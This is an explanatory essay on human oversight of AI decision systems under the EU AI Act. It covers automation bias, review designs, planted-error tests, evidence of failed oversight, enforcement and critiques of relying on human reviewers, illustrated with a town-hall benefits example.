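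Judging a case before seeing the system's output can reduce accuracy when the system is usually right. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who first worked alone scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show how many mistakes working alone first would prevent.

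The transcripts also suggested that the AI's supposedly independent opinion leaned towards the answer the doctor had already typed in. A supplier should therefore calculate the score before the caseworker enters her decision, or keep her decision out of the model's input. Otherwise the score may partly repeat her decision.

Judging first also benefited participants in a personnel selection experiment by Langer, König and Busch (2020). Those who looked at the candidates before receiving an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions and felt more capable than those who received the ranking first. For the town hall, the main argument is that a caseworker who must decide without the score has to read the file, even if the score later sways her. That reading takes time, and a town hall that bought the system to avoid it will see little point in the measure.

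### Pauses and written reasons

Hiding the score is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before accepting a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. It describes an earlier experiment in which over-reliance was lower among people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong than among people who only received explanations. Users tended to find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

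These measures do not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that in one-off decisions they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Benefits caseworkers also make the same kind of decision repeatedly, and by her hundredth file, a caseworker may click through a prompt as automatically as she accepted the score.

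The crudest measure is a forced pause. Locking the "accept" button for 30 seconds on each of the town hall's 600 daily files would take up 300 of the 1,260 minutes its three caseworkers have each day, but they would not have to spend that time checking the payslips.

A written reason is more useful if it has to refer to the file. A reviewer can write "I agree with the assessment" in two seconds without reading anything, but will find it harder to name the document that settles the case without having opened one. The supplier should require a reason for acceptances as well as overrides, because requiring one only for overrides makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

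### Explanations and confidence displays

Explanations help reviewers interpret the output correctly, as Article 14(4)(c) requires, but they do not reliably prevent reviewers from trusting the system too much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation can make a wrong score more convincing, as the supportive citations seem to have done for the physicians in the dermatology study.

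*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. Suppose the screen gives the reason for a refusal as "household income €300 above the limit" and links to the three payslips behind the figure. If the system counted a lodger's payslip by mistake, the caseworker can open it and see the lodger's name within seconds. If the screen instead lists "income stability" and "household profile" as the main factors, she would have to redo the whole assessment to find the error, so she will probably trust the list or ignore it.

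Confidence displays have worked somewhat better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, while textual explanations changed little. The EDPS recommends both confidence scores and a clear rationale for each output.

A confidence figure can also mislead, because it covers only the uncertainty the system represents. The software may correctly read €1,400 on a payslip and report 98% confidence, even though the €1,400 belongs to the lodger. A supplier that displays confidence should check whether outputs marked "90%" are right about nine times in ten, separately for groups such as self-employed parents. It should also state on the screen what the percentage refers to.

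### Warnings, responsibility and training

A warning is the easiest measure to implement and the one closest to the wording of Article 14(4)(b). *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) tested one in a simulated recruitment task with 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students. Each participant used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers built in three errors for each job: the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

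One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it afterwards.

The warning led to more checking but not to better choices. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the basic group. The warned group chose 4.39 suitable applicants out of five and the basic group 4.10, which was not a significant difference. For the second job, the figures were 4.39 and 4.46. The warned group's significant extra checking for that job was of chatbot interview transcripts, although the errors were visible on other pages. The warned group still rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72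 in the basic group.

Every group averaged more than four correct choices, so the task was easy and left little room for improvement. Still, the result shows why a supplier shouldn't count clicks as proof that a warning works. A caseworker can learn where to look from a warning like "The system often counts a lodger's wages as family income, so check the name on each payslip", but not from "Check everything".

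The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) also studied personnel selection, and found that neither stressing responsibility nor explaining the AI's shortcomings changed the relationship between how broadly people searched and how well they selected. Both results raise doubts about the approach of Spain's AESIA, which interprets Article 14(4)(b) partly as a duty to make people aware that the final responsibility is theirs.

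Raising the stakes only partly helps keep a reviewer's judgement independent. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 17 percentage points. When the stakes were higher, the drop was still 11 points, and people were just as reluctant to withhold judgement.

However, accountability reduced automation bias in older flight simulations. Kupfer and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the difference, citing research in which people made better decisions when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer only for the result. A team leader who follows this research would ask a caseworker which documents she compared, rather than judging her only by whether the family later won an appeal.

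Training seems to work better when people experience the system's errors. In process-control studies that Kupfer and colleagues describe, participants who had encountered system errors during training relied on the system less afterwards. Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, studied face matching and the prediction of reoffending, two of the fields the AI Act covers. Briefly showing people a system's performance before they used it helped them judge when to trust it and reduced over-reliance on poor systems. The participants were not professionals, and the effect could fade over months of mostly correct scores. General instruction on AI did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from over-reliance.

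### AESIA's forced errors

AESIA's non-binding guide of 10 December 2025 recommends countering automation bias with training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider builds the mode. The deployer uses it before the system goes live and as a training exercise, and analyses how people respond.

In the guide's example on aid to families, the system proposes a range of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. Entering the correct range matters because an official who has come to distrust every proposal could pass a test that only required rejecting them. In the insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values, and the doctor must supply the right one.

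AESIA treats training as part of a wider governance model. The provider supplies guidelines, and the deployer adapts them to its organisation with a team that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. Training should cover the system's safeguards, its interface and how to manage risks, and end by assessing whether people have understood it. In the insulin example, AESIA asks for particular attention whenever a new version changes the data or the model. Without it, a caseworker who has learned that the software misreads irregular incomes may keep looking for an error that an update has removed.

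The guide also says the system should explain to families why they received a certain amount or nothing, and what would have led to a grant. AESIA presents this as transparency, but it also lets families check the decision, and they know their case better than anyone in the town hall. For example, a mother who reads that her household earns €2,900 will notice if the lodger's income was included by mistake.

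AESIA's guide would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live operation they could cause a real mistake. The guide cites no trial of the technique. The restriction also has a drawback, because people who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual. Kupfer and colleagues instead suggest deliberately programming errors into decision support systems and pointing them out when users overlook them. Airport security software similarly projects images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

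The safest compromise for a benefits office is a test copy of the live system, filled with invented families so that a missed error cannot cause a real family to be refused benefits. Caseworkers could use it for an hour each month without knowing which files contain errors. The errors should include omissions as well as wrong scores. If half the files contain errors, staff will practise for a system much worse than the one they use, but if only one in a hundred does, an hour's test will probably contain none. The office will have to accept a higher error rate in the test than in real work, and treat the results as an optimistic estimate of its caseworkers' alertness.

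### Limits on workload and rotation

These measures help only caseworkers who have time to use them. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that medical experts gave the AI's estimate about as much weight as their own first estimate, and suggests that they relied on it more under time pressure. A daily limit on files would reduce this pressure. The supplier could put the limit in the instructions for use, or the deployer could set it as part of the "necessary support" under Article 26(2).

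An organisation that cannot do this for every case has to choose how to use its reviewers' time. Estévez Almenzar had people compare 543 pairs of facial images that two recognition models had also assessed. Human checks improved the combined accuracy more when reviewers started with the pairs on which the models disagreed than when the order depended only on the machine's own certainty. The town hall could do the same if it bought a second scoring model, but reviewers would then look last at the cases where both models make the same mistake with high confidence.

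Rotation has less evidence behind it. Automation bias tends to develop when a system has worked without errors for a long time, so moving staff between scored files and other work might keep them more alert. A regular day on which caseworkers decide files without any score may be the more useful form, because it also preserves the skill they need when the system fails. Rotation slows the work somewhat, and families may have to deal with more than one caseworker.

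### Two people, separately

Article 14(5) sets a specific safeguard for remote biometric identification, where a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under the text on the European Commission's website, a deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. For example, if cameras at a stadium match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two trained employees must separately confirm the match before anyone turns him away.

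EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from this requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself. But the exemption covers the authorities with the most obvious uses for these systems and the greatest power over the people they identify. If many states use the exemption, asylum seekers could have weaker protection against false matches than football fans.

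The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer helps only to the extent that she catches what the first one misses. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of the false matches, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If each misses 20% of cases and their misses are independent, both will miss the same case 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%.

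| Correlation between misses | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | False matches that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 120 |
| 1 | 100% | 200 |

One reviewer alone would miss 200 errors. A second reviewer would catch 160 of these if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but only 80 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. The reduction in the second reviewer's benefit is proportional to the correlation.

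Two reviewers can miss the same errors because the first one's answer influences the second. A reviewer who sees a colleague's "confirmed" may look for reasons to agree. Working together does not help either. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

Separate verification removes this influence but leaves others, such as how alike the faces are. Participants in Estévez Almenzar's study were less sure that two faces belonged to different people when the faces were similar in gender expression and ethnic appearance. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) finds that people's ability to spot false matches also depends on the recognition algorithm and its security setting. One plausible reason is that a stricter setting removes the obvious false matches and leaves the lookalikes.

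In the lung pathology trial, pathologists and the AI were also often wrong on the same cases. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of the 120 observations with a wrong output. In 81 of those 93, however, the pathologist had already been wrong without AI, so hiding the output would not have prevented the error.

Both reviewers also know that the system has proposed a match, and both may see the same similarity score. A deployer could reduce this shared influence by giving each reviewer several candidate faces without marking the system's choice. Article 14(5) does not require this, and AESIA asks only that the governance model include a procedure for separate verification.

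The rule also leads to more true matches being rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches and both must confirm, independent reviewers together reject almost 10%. That increase is reasonable where a false match could lead to an arrest, but less so in a search for a missing child.

### A review procedure for the town hall

Article 14(5) does not require two people to separately verify the results of the town hall's scoring system, but the town hall can apply that check to refusals, which do the most harm when they are wrong. Before the system goes live, each caseworker works through test files containing deliberate errors and is told which errors she missed. She repeats the exercise every month and after each major update.

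The software calculates the score but hides it while the caseworker reads the documents. She records the family's income, household size and rent, along with a provisional decision and the document that settles it. The screen then shows the score and the figures behind it. If those figures differ from hers, she checks the disputed fact before she decides. Whenever she refuses, a second caseworker reads the file without seeing the score or the first decision. If the two disagree, the team leader decides. The log records every step, including any change of mind after the score appeared.

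The times and numbers below are assumptions for a day with 600 applications:

| Step | Files | Minutes per file | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file and decide provisionally | 600 | 8 | 4,800 |
| Compare with the score | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Check a disputed fact | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Second reading of a refusal | 120 | 8 | 960 |
| Total | | | 6,660 |

This is 111 hours of work, or about seven hours each for 16 caseworkers, not counting the team leader's time. Deciding every file by hand would take only 100 hours, so the software no longer saves staff time. It works as a second opinion, and is worth its price only if it catches enough of the caseworkers' mistakes.

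The second reading is the easiest step to evaluate. Suppose the system wrongly recommends refusal 20 times a day and the first caseworkers miss 20% of these errors, which leaves four. If the second readers' misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first readers', 2.4 wrongful refusals remain. The 960 minutes of second reading then prevent 1.6 wrongful refusals, or one for every ten hours of work. If the misses were independent, the same time would prevent 3.2, or one for every five hours. Hiding the first decision from the second reader takes almost no effort and could bring the town hall closer to five hours.

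A town hall that cannot employ 16 caseworkers could have them read fewer files. The selection would have to include more than the 120 files in which the system recommends refusal, because otherwise caseworkers would know the recommendation for every file they received, and hiding the score would be pointless. The town hall could add, for example, 120 randomly chosen files in which the system recommends a grant. At nine minutes each, the 240 files would take 36 hours, or six caseworkers, plus the time for disputed facts and second readings. The other 360 families would receive grants without anyone having read their files, so the town hall would need a law that allows it to automate those decisions.

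## How a failure of oversight could be detected and proved

Suppose a family learns that the town hall refused it aid because the software had counted a lodger's wages. The file contains the caseworker's name, the time and the word "confirmed". The family suspects that she never opened the payslips. The town hall replies that she reviewed the case and made an honest mistake, and the file is consistent with both accounts.

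The dispute is hard to settle because Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do. An authority can easily check that the town hall appointed and trained someone, but Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, considers these steps a poor proxy for the ability to catch a wrong output. The paperwork can stay perfect while that ability decays, which Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says happens when the system is good.

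### What a review leaves behind

If the log shows that the caseworker opened the file at 10:02:00 and accepted the refusal at 10:02:09, she did not read three payslips. It is easier to disprove a review with time stamps than to prove one, since ten minutes on a file may mean careful reading or a phone call. Patterns across many files are more informative. A caseworker who spends about 40 seconds on every file, whether it has two pages or sixty, is probably not reading them.

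A log of clicks may still leave out what she had in front of her. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) distinguishes recording an override from being able to show, six months later, what the reviewer saw, which model version produced the output and whether she could still intervene. Another participant, Royce Priem, points out that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so they cannot be documented later. These are opinions, without data on how common the gap is, but the point clearly applies to the town hall. If the supplier updates the software in June, nobody may be able to reproduce the screen from March. The log should store the model version, the score and explanation as displayed, the documents she opened, and whether the refusal letter had already gone out.

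Deployers need to keep logs for only six months, so a family that sues after eight months may find that the logs have been deleted. As soon as the family complains, it should ask the town hall to preserve them.

A low *override rate* looks like an obvious sign of rubber-stamping, but very different reviewers can produce the same rate. Suppose two towns each process 600 applications a day, and nobody overrides a correct output:

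| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 5%, or 30 a day | 2%, or 12 a day |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | 40% | 100% |
| Overrides | 12 a day, or 2% of cases | 12 a day, or 2% of cases |
| Wrong outputs that remain | 18 a day | 0 |

An inspector who sees only the 2% rate can't tell these towns apart. A third town that reversed 12 correct outputs a day and caught no errors would have the same rate.

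Comparisons within one office are more useful. If the town hall assigns files at random and its caseworkers override the system in 2% of them on average, one caseworker's record of no overrides in 1,000 files is very unlikely to be due to chance. She may be right and the others wrong, but the inspector has a good reason to look at her files.

*Written reasons* can be strong evidence that a caseworker reviewed the file if they mention something missing from the system's output, such as a remark in the family's letter. The same sentence in 200 files suggests the opposite. Inspectors should also check when the reasons were written, because those added after a complaint may have been written only to defend the result. They should check who or what drafted them too, since language models can now produce a specific paragraph about the third payslip for every file, whether or not a caseworker has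 opened it. Bauer argues that expert documents in general no longer prove that anyone did the work once persuasive ones take very little effort to produce.

### Fifty planted errors

To measure how many wrong outputs caseworkers catch, someone has to know which outputs are wrong. Planted errors, which also serve as a training exercise, make this possible. Suppose the town hall mixes 50 of them with correct outputs in a test copy of the system, and its caseworkers catch 20. The estimated catch rate is 20/50 = 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about

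0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) = 0.40 ± 0.14,

or roughly 26% to 54%. This is precise enough to contradict a supplier that promised a catch rate of 80%, but not to settle whether the true rate is 35% or 50%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points would take about 370 planted errors. The result also describes the office and not any one person, because 16 caseworkers would see only about three errors each. If a few of them account for most of the misses, the formula makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

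With the catch rate, the town hall can also use the override rate to estimate how many outputs are wrong. If caseworkers justifiably override 2% of real outputs and catch 40% of the wrong ones, about 0.02/0.40 = 5% of outputs are wrong. The town hall can conclude that it resembles the first town in the table, where 18 errors a day get through. Allowing for the margin of error in the catch rate, between 3.7% and 7.6% of outputs are wrong. The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If caseworkers look harder during a test, the real catch rate is lower and more errors get through than calculated.

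### Expert testimony

None of this proves why the caseworker missed the lodger's wages in one file. Laux and Ruschemeier think a single decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, since psychologists need many data points and usually an experiment. Bauer cites a crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias. A crossover study can compare the same people's work with and without AI, but a court has only the decision the caseworker made with the score on her screen.

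The court could order a re-enactment, though Laux and Ruschemeier expect that to be too slow and expensive. A standardised test of automation bias might one day be cheaper. They are cautious about its value as evidence, because psychologists still disagree about how well the Implicit Association Test, which measures unconscious social biases, predicts behaviour.

For now, expert testimony on the conditions of oversight seems to be the most practical method. An expert could examine the time stamps, the on-screen warnings, the training and the caseload. In a town hall where three caseworkers handle 600 files a day, the most damaging evidence would be that each caseworker has only 2.1 minutes per file. This would show that nobody could have read every file properly, but not that a particular caseworker skipped a particular file.

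The choice of expert may also matter. The CJEU does little fact-finding of its own. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, in earlier cases with uncertain science it considered the experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions. A supplier's own psychologist may therefore be less convincing than an independent one.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that automation bias, once proved, could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed to make overseers aware of it. That seems reasonable for a pattern of missed errors, but it would be too strict for a single lapse, because even a well-trained caseworker sometimes relies too much on a score.

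### Checklists and empirical tests

An authority cannot have a psychologist study human oversight at every organisation that uses a high-risk AI system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two opposite approaches to routine checks. One is a checklist, in which an auditor turns Article 14 into items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers have been told about their tendency to trust it too much. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains a more demanding list for hiring tools, with questions such as how often staff monitor the system and whether they can adjust a ranking outside predefined exceptional cases. An employer can answer all of these questions in writing without anyone observing a recruiter at work.

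In an empirical test, overseers use the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation. These tests give direct evidence of effectiveness, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not apply in another office, or in the same office after an update or a change of staff, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion.

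According to the paper, almost any arrangement could count as compliant without testable standards, especially if auditors accept justifications that the organisation wrote afterwards. Small companies without a compliance department would find the uncertainty hardest to manage. One solution the paper suggests is to start with a checklist and add an empirical test if the results are unclear.

That solution is weak because the most misleading checklists give clear results. A town hall that ticks every box but allows only two minutes per file would never reach the second stage. It would be better to choose who gets tested based on the risk to the people affected. The workload is also manageable for simple office work. A test with 100 files, half of them containing errors, takes 15 hours at nine minutes per file, or less than one hour for each of 16 caseworkers, though somebody still has to invent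 realistic files and analyse the results.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that is more thorough than a checklist but doesn't require an experiment. An organisation uses it to describe who monitors the system, which signals they receive, how they assess a risk and what they can do about it. When the researchers applied it to hiring, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. A checklist that only recorded whether the employer had appointed overseers would not have revealed this.

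### Poor detection or reluctance to object

A caseworker may let a wrong score pass because she doesn't notice the error or because she hesitates to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate these two causes. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. *Response bias* is how readily she reports an error when she has some evidence of one.

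In the standard version of the theory, *H* is the share of wrong outputs that a person questions and *F* is the share of correct outputs that she questions. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and response bias *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d′* means better detection, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to object. Three imaginary caseworkers show the difference:

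| Caseworker | Wrong outputs questioned | Correct outputs questioned | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 4% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Beatriz | 70% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Clara | 70% | 4% | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Beatriz catches far more errors than Ana, but only because she objects more readily, and she also questions four times as many correct outputs. Clara is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. A test that contained only wrong outputs would rate Beatriz and Clara equally, so a test with planted errors must also include correct cases.

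Identifying where oversight failed could help a court decide who was responsible. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. If the screen never showed the lodger's payslip, the supplier is probably at fault. If the payslip was there but she had no time to look, the town hall's staffing is the more likely cause. If she saw the problem but stayed silent because her manager criticises overrides, better explanations on the screen would not have helped.

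### When people disagree about the right answer

All these measurements require a known right answer. A lodger's payslip provides one, but questions of fairness often have none. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The threshold resembles the four-fifths rule in US employment law. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024) explains that a lower ratio creates a presumption of adverse impact under that rule.

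Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, and their ratio is 75%, below the threshold. The overseer sees the figures but judges the process fair and leaves the list unchanged. She may have relied on the system too much, or she may have read the applications and found good reasons for each choice. With groups this small, one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal.

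Larger numbers do not fully solve the problem. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, chance would hardly ever produce such a gap, but the ratio still would not show which applicants the system had wrongly rejected. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's threshold does not bind the overseer. She has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. An overseer who approved the 75% list therefore missed an error by the provider's standard, but may have made no error under the law.

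Langer and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a standard as part of any signal detection analysis of unfairness. An employer could choose one before using the system, for example by requiring a second recruiter to reread all rejections whenever the ratio falls below 80%. An authority could then check whether the rereading took place, even if people disagreed about whether the first list was fair.

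### Complaints, inspections and fines

Article 85, as amended, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A trade union or charity could therefore complain, as could the family. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

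If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system's compliance with the whole Act. It can order corrections within at most 15 working days, or have the system withdrawn. Article 82 lets it require measures if a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This could matter for oversight, because the authority could act on a high number of uncaught errors without first proving that the system could not be "effectively" overseen.

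Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority under Article 77. If the documents are insufficient, they can ask the authority to organise a test of the system "through technical means". It is unclear whether the test may include the caseworkers who check the system's scores. A purely technical test would measure the scores but not how caseworkers check them.

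The best evidence may come from insiders. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of the Act. A caseworker, for example, could report that her rota gives her only two minutes per file, which an outsider wouldn't know.

Article 99 sets fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that breach their duties, including compliance with Article 14, and for deployers that breach their duties under Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure, so a small supplier with a turnover of EUR 20 million would risk at most EUR 600,000. When setting the amount, authorities consider the number of people affected, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and the measures the organisation had taken. Records of honest tests could reduce a fine, but a company that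 had seen bad results and ignored them would look worse than one that had never tested. Companies may wrongly conclude from this that they should not test at all.

Giving an authority misleading information carries a separate fine of up to EUR 7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This should discourage anyone from inventing review records after a complaint, but none of the money goes to the family.

### The right to an explanation

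Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of almost any Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions, it also applies when a caseworker actually made the decision.

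The explanation of the system's role could become evidence. If the town hall replies that the caseworker compared the score with the payslips, the family can ask which payslips, and the answer may not match the log. However, Article 99(4) does not list a breach of Article 86 among the infringements subject to the EUR 15 million fine, so the penalties depend more on national rules.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In February 2025, the CJEU interpreted the GDPR's right to an explanation of solely automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing EUR 10 a month because an automated credit check found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither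 a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

For the family, such an explanation might read: "With EUR 1,400 less monthly income, the system would have recommended a grant." The parents would immediately recognise that amount as the lodger's wages and so find the system's error, but they would still not know whether the caseworker had looked for it.

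### Going to court

The family may not need to know this. In an administrative appeal, it can usually challenge the refusal by showing that the income figure was wrong or, depending on national law, that the town hall failed to investigate the facts or give adequate reasons. Proving a mistake in the file is much easier than proving a state of mind. But an appeal may correct only one decision and leave the other 17 errors from that day uncorrected.

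A claim that nobody really reviewed the case belongs under Article 22 of the GDPR. This helps the family because whoever is responsible for the data processing must be able to demonstrate compliance. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had done. If a court finds an infringement, the family can also claim compensation, but it must prove damage and a causal link.

Civil claims against the supplier are harder. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement, requires disclosure of evidence and creates rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation, including for technically complex cases. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it could help a patient whose insulin pump gave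 a wrong dose, but not a family that lost only a benefit.

Bauer expects contracts to settle many disputes about human oversight until late 2027. A company that sells human-checked assessments could promise to pay if its checks fail. To compensate the buyer fully on average, the payment must be at least *v*/*θ*, where *v* is the value at stake and *θ* is the probability that the buyer can establish the failure. If the buyer can prove only half of failures, the company must promise twice the value. Failures are harder to prove if the checking tool runs on the same underlying model as the system it checks, because both then tend to make the same mistakes. In Bauer's analysis, courts in some countries, including Austria and the United States, would limit such a clause to roughly the actual loss. The model is theoretical and uses calibrated values, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised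 the legal interest on which a larger payment would depend.

### What authorities can enforce today

No authority can enforce Articles 14 and 26 before December 2027. Articles 85 and 86 were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026. A family could therefore argue that it can already demand an explanation under Article 86. The town hall would reply that the rules classifying its system as high-risk do not apply yet, and the Act's wording supports both arguments.

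Data protection authorities are in the best position to act now, because they can already investigate token reviews under the GDPR. It is much less certain that market surveillance authorities are ready. The Act's chapter on national governance has applied since August 2025, but in July 2026 recital 2 of the Digital Omnibus on AI still cited delays in creating national frameworks. Under the Act, the EDPS, which has already studied human oversight closely, is the market surveillance authority for AI systems that the EU's own institutions use. Spain's AESIA can build on its sandbox and its guide, but measuring whether caseworkers catch wrong scores requires test files, staff time and people who can design an experiment, and a member state can name an authority without providing these.

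## Whether the law should rely on human review

If authorities struggle to measure whether caseworkers catch wrong scores, it is fair to ask why the law relies on caseworkers at all. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that it relies on them far too much. He surveyed 41 documents that call for human oversight of public algorithms, including the GDPR and the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise the discretion of the person who decides, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument runs as follows:

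1. Legislators let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People cannot reliably do what this condition asks of them.
3. The condition therefore leaves the risks in place, but makes the algorithms look safe enough to adopt.
4. When something goes wrong, the overseer takes the blame instead of those who built or bought the algorithm.

Green does not conclude that algorithms should run without people. He wants legislators to stop treating the individual overseer as the main protection.

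### Whether people can do what the law asks

As evidence that people oversee algorithms badly, Green cites London police officers who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites American judges who often jailed defendants despite algorithmic recommendations to release them.

"Cannot" is too strong. Reviewers in experiments have followed anywhere from about one in twelve wrong outputs to most of them, and Green mentions a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of its errors. But the evidence does support the weaker claim that nobody can assume oversight works in a particular office without testing it, and that is enough for his argument.

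Green also explains why training may not be enough. Drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", he points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. However, a caseworker can correct the software without being better at prediction if she has information it lacks, for example that a payslip belongs to the lodger. If she sees only the data the software uses, Bainbridge's point is much harder to answer.

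### False security

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because the score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to change some, the judge's discretion does not make it more accurate.

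Cases like this show that courts and agencies cite human oversight when they defend algorithms. But the claim about false security depends on how many of these algorithms governments would otherwise have rejected, which the cases don't show.

Article 14 is also less open to this objection than some of the policies Green surveyed, because it adds oversight to the requirements on data, accuracy and documentation without replacing them. The supplier therefore cannot excuse a bad model by pointing to the caseworker.

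The objection applies better to Article 22 of the GDPR and to the exemption for pattern-detecting tools in Article 6(3) of the AI Act. Under both, a reviewer's involvement removes other protections, so a family is worse off if the reviewer does no real checking and nobody finds out.

Part of Green's objection would apply even if overseers corrected every error. A system that should not exist would still be unjust, and its critics would find it harder to oppose. His examples are police facial recognition and predictive policing. The AI Act addresses this objection with its list of banned practices, which Green considered minimal in the 2021 proposal.

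### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the operator, as the nearest human, takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

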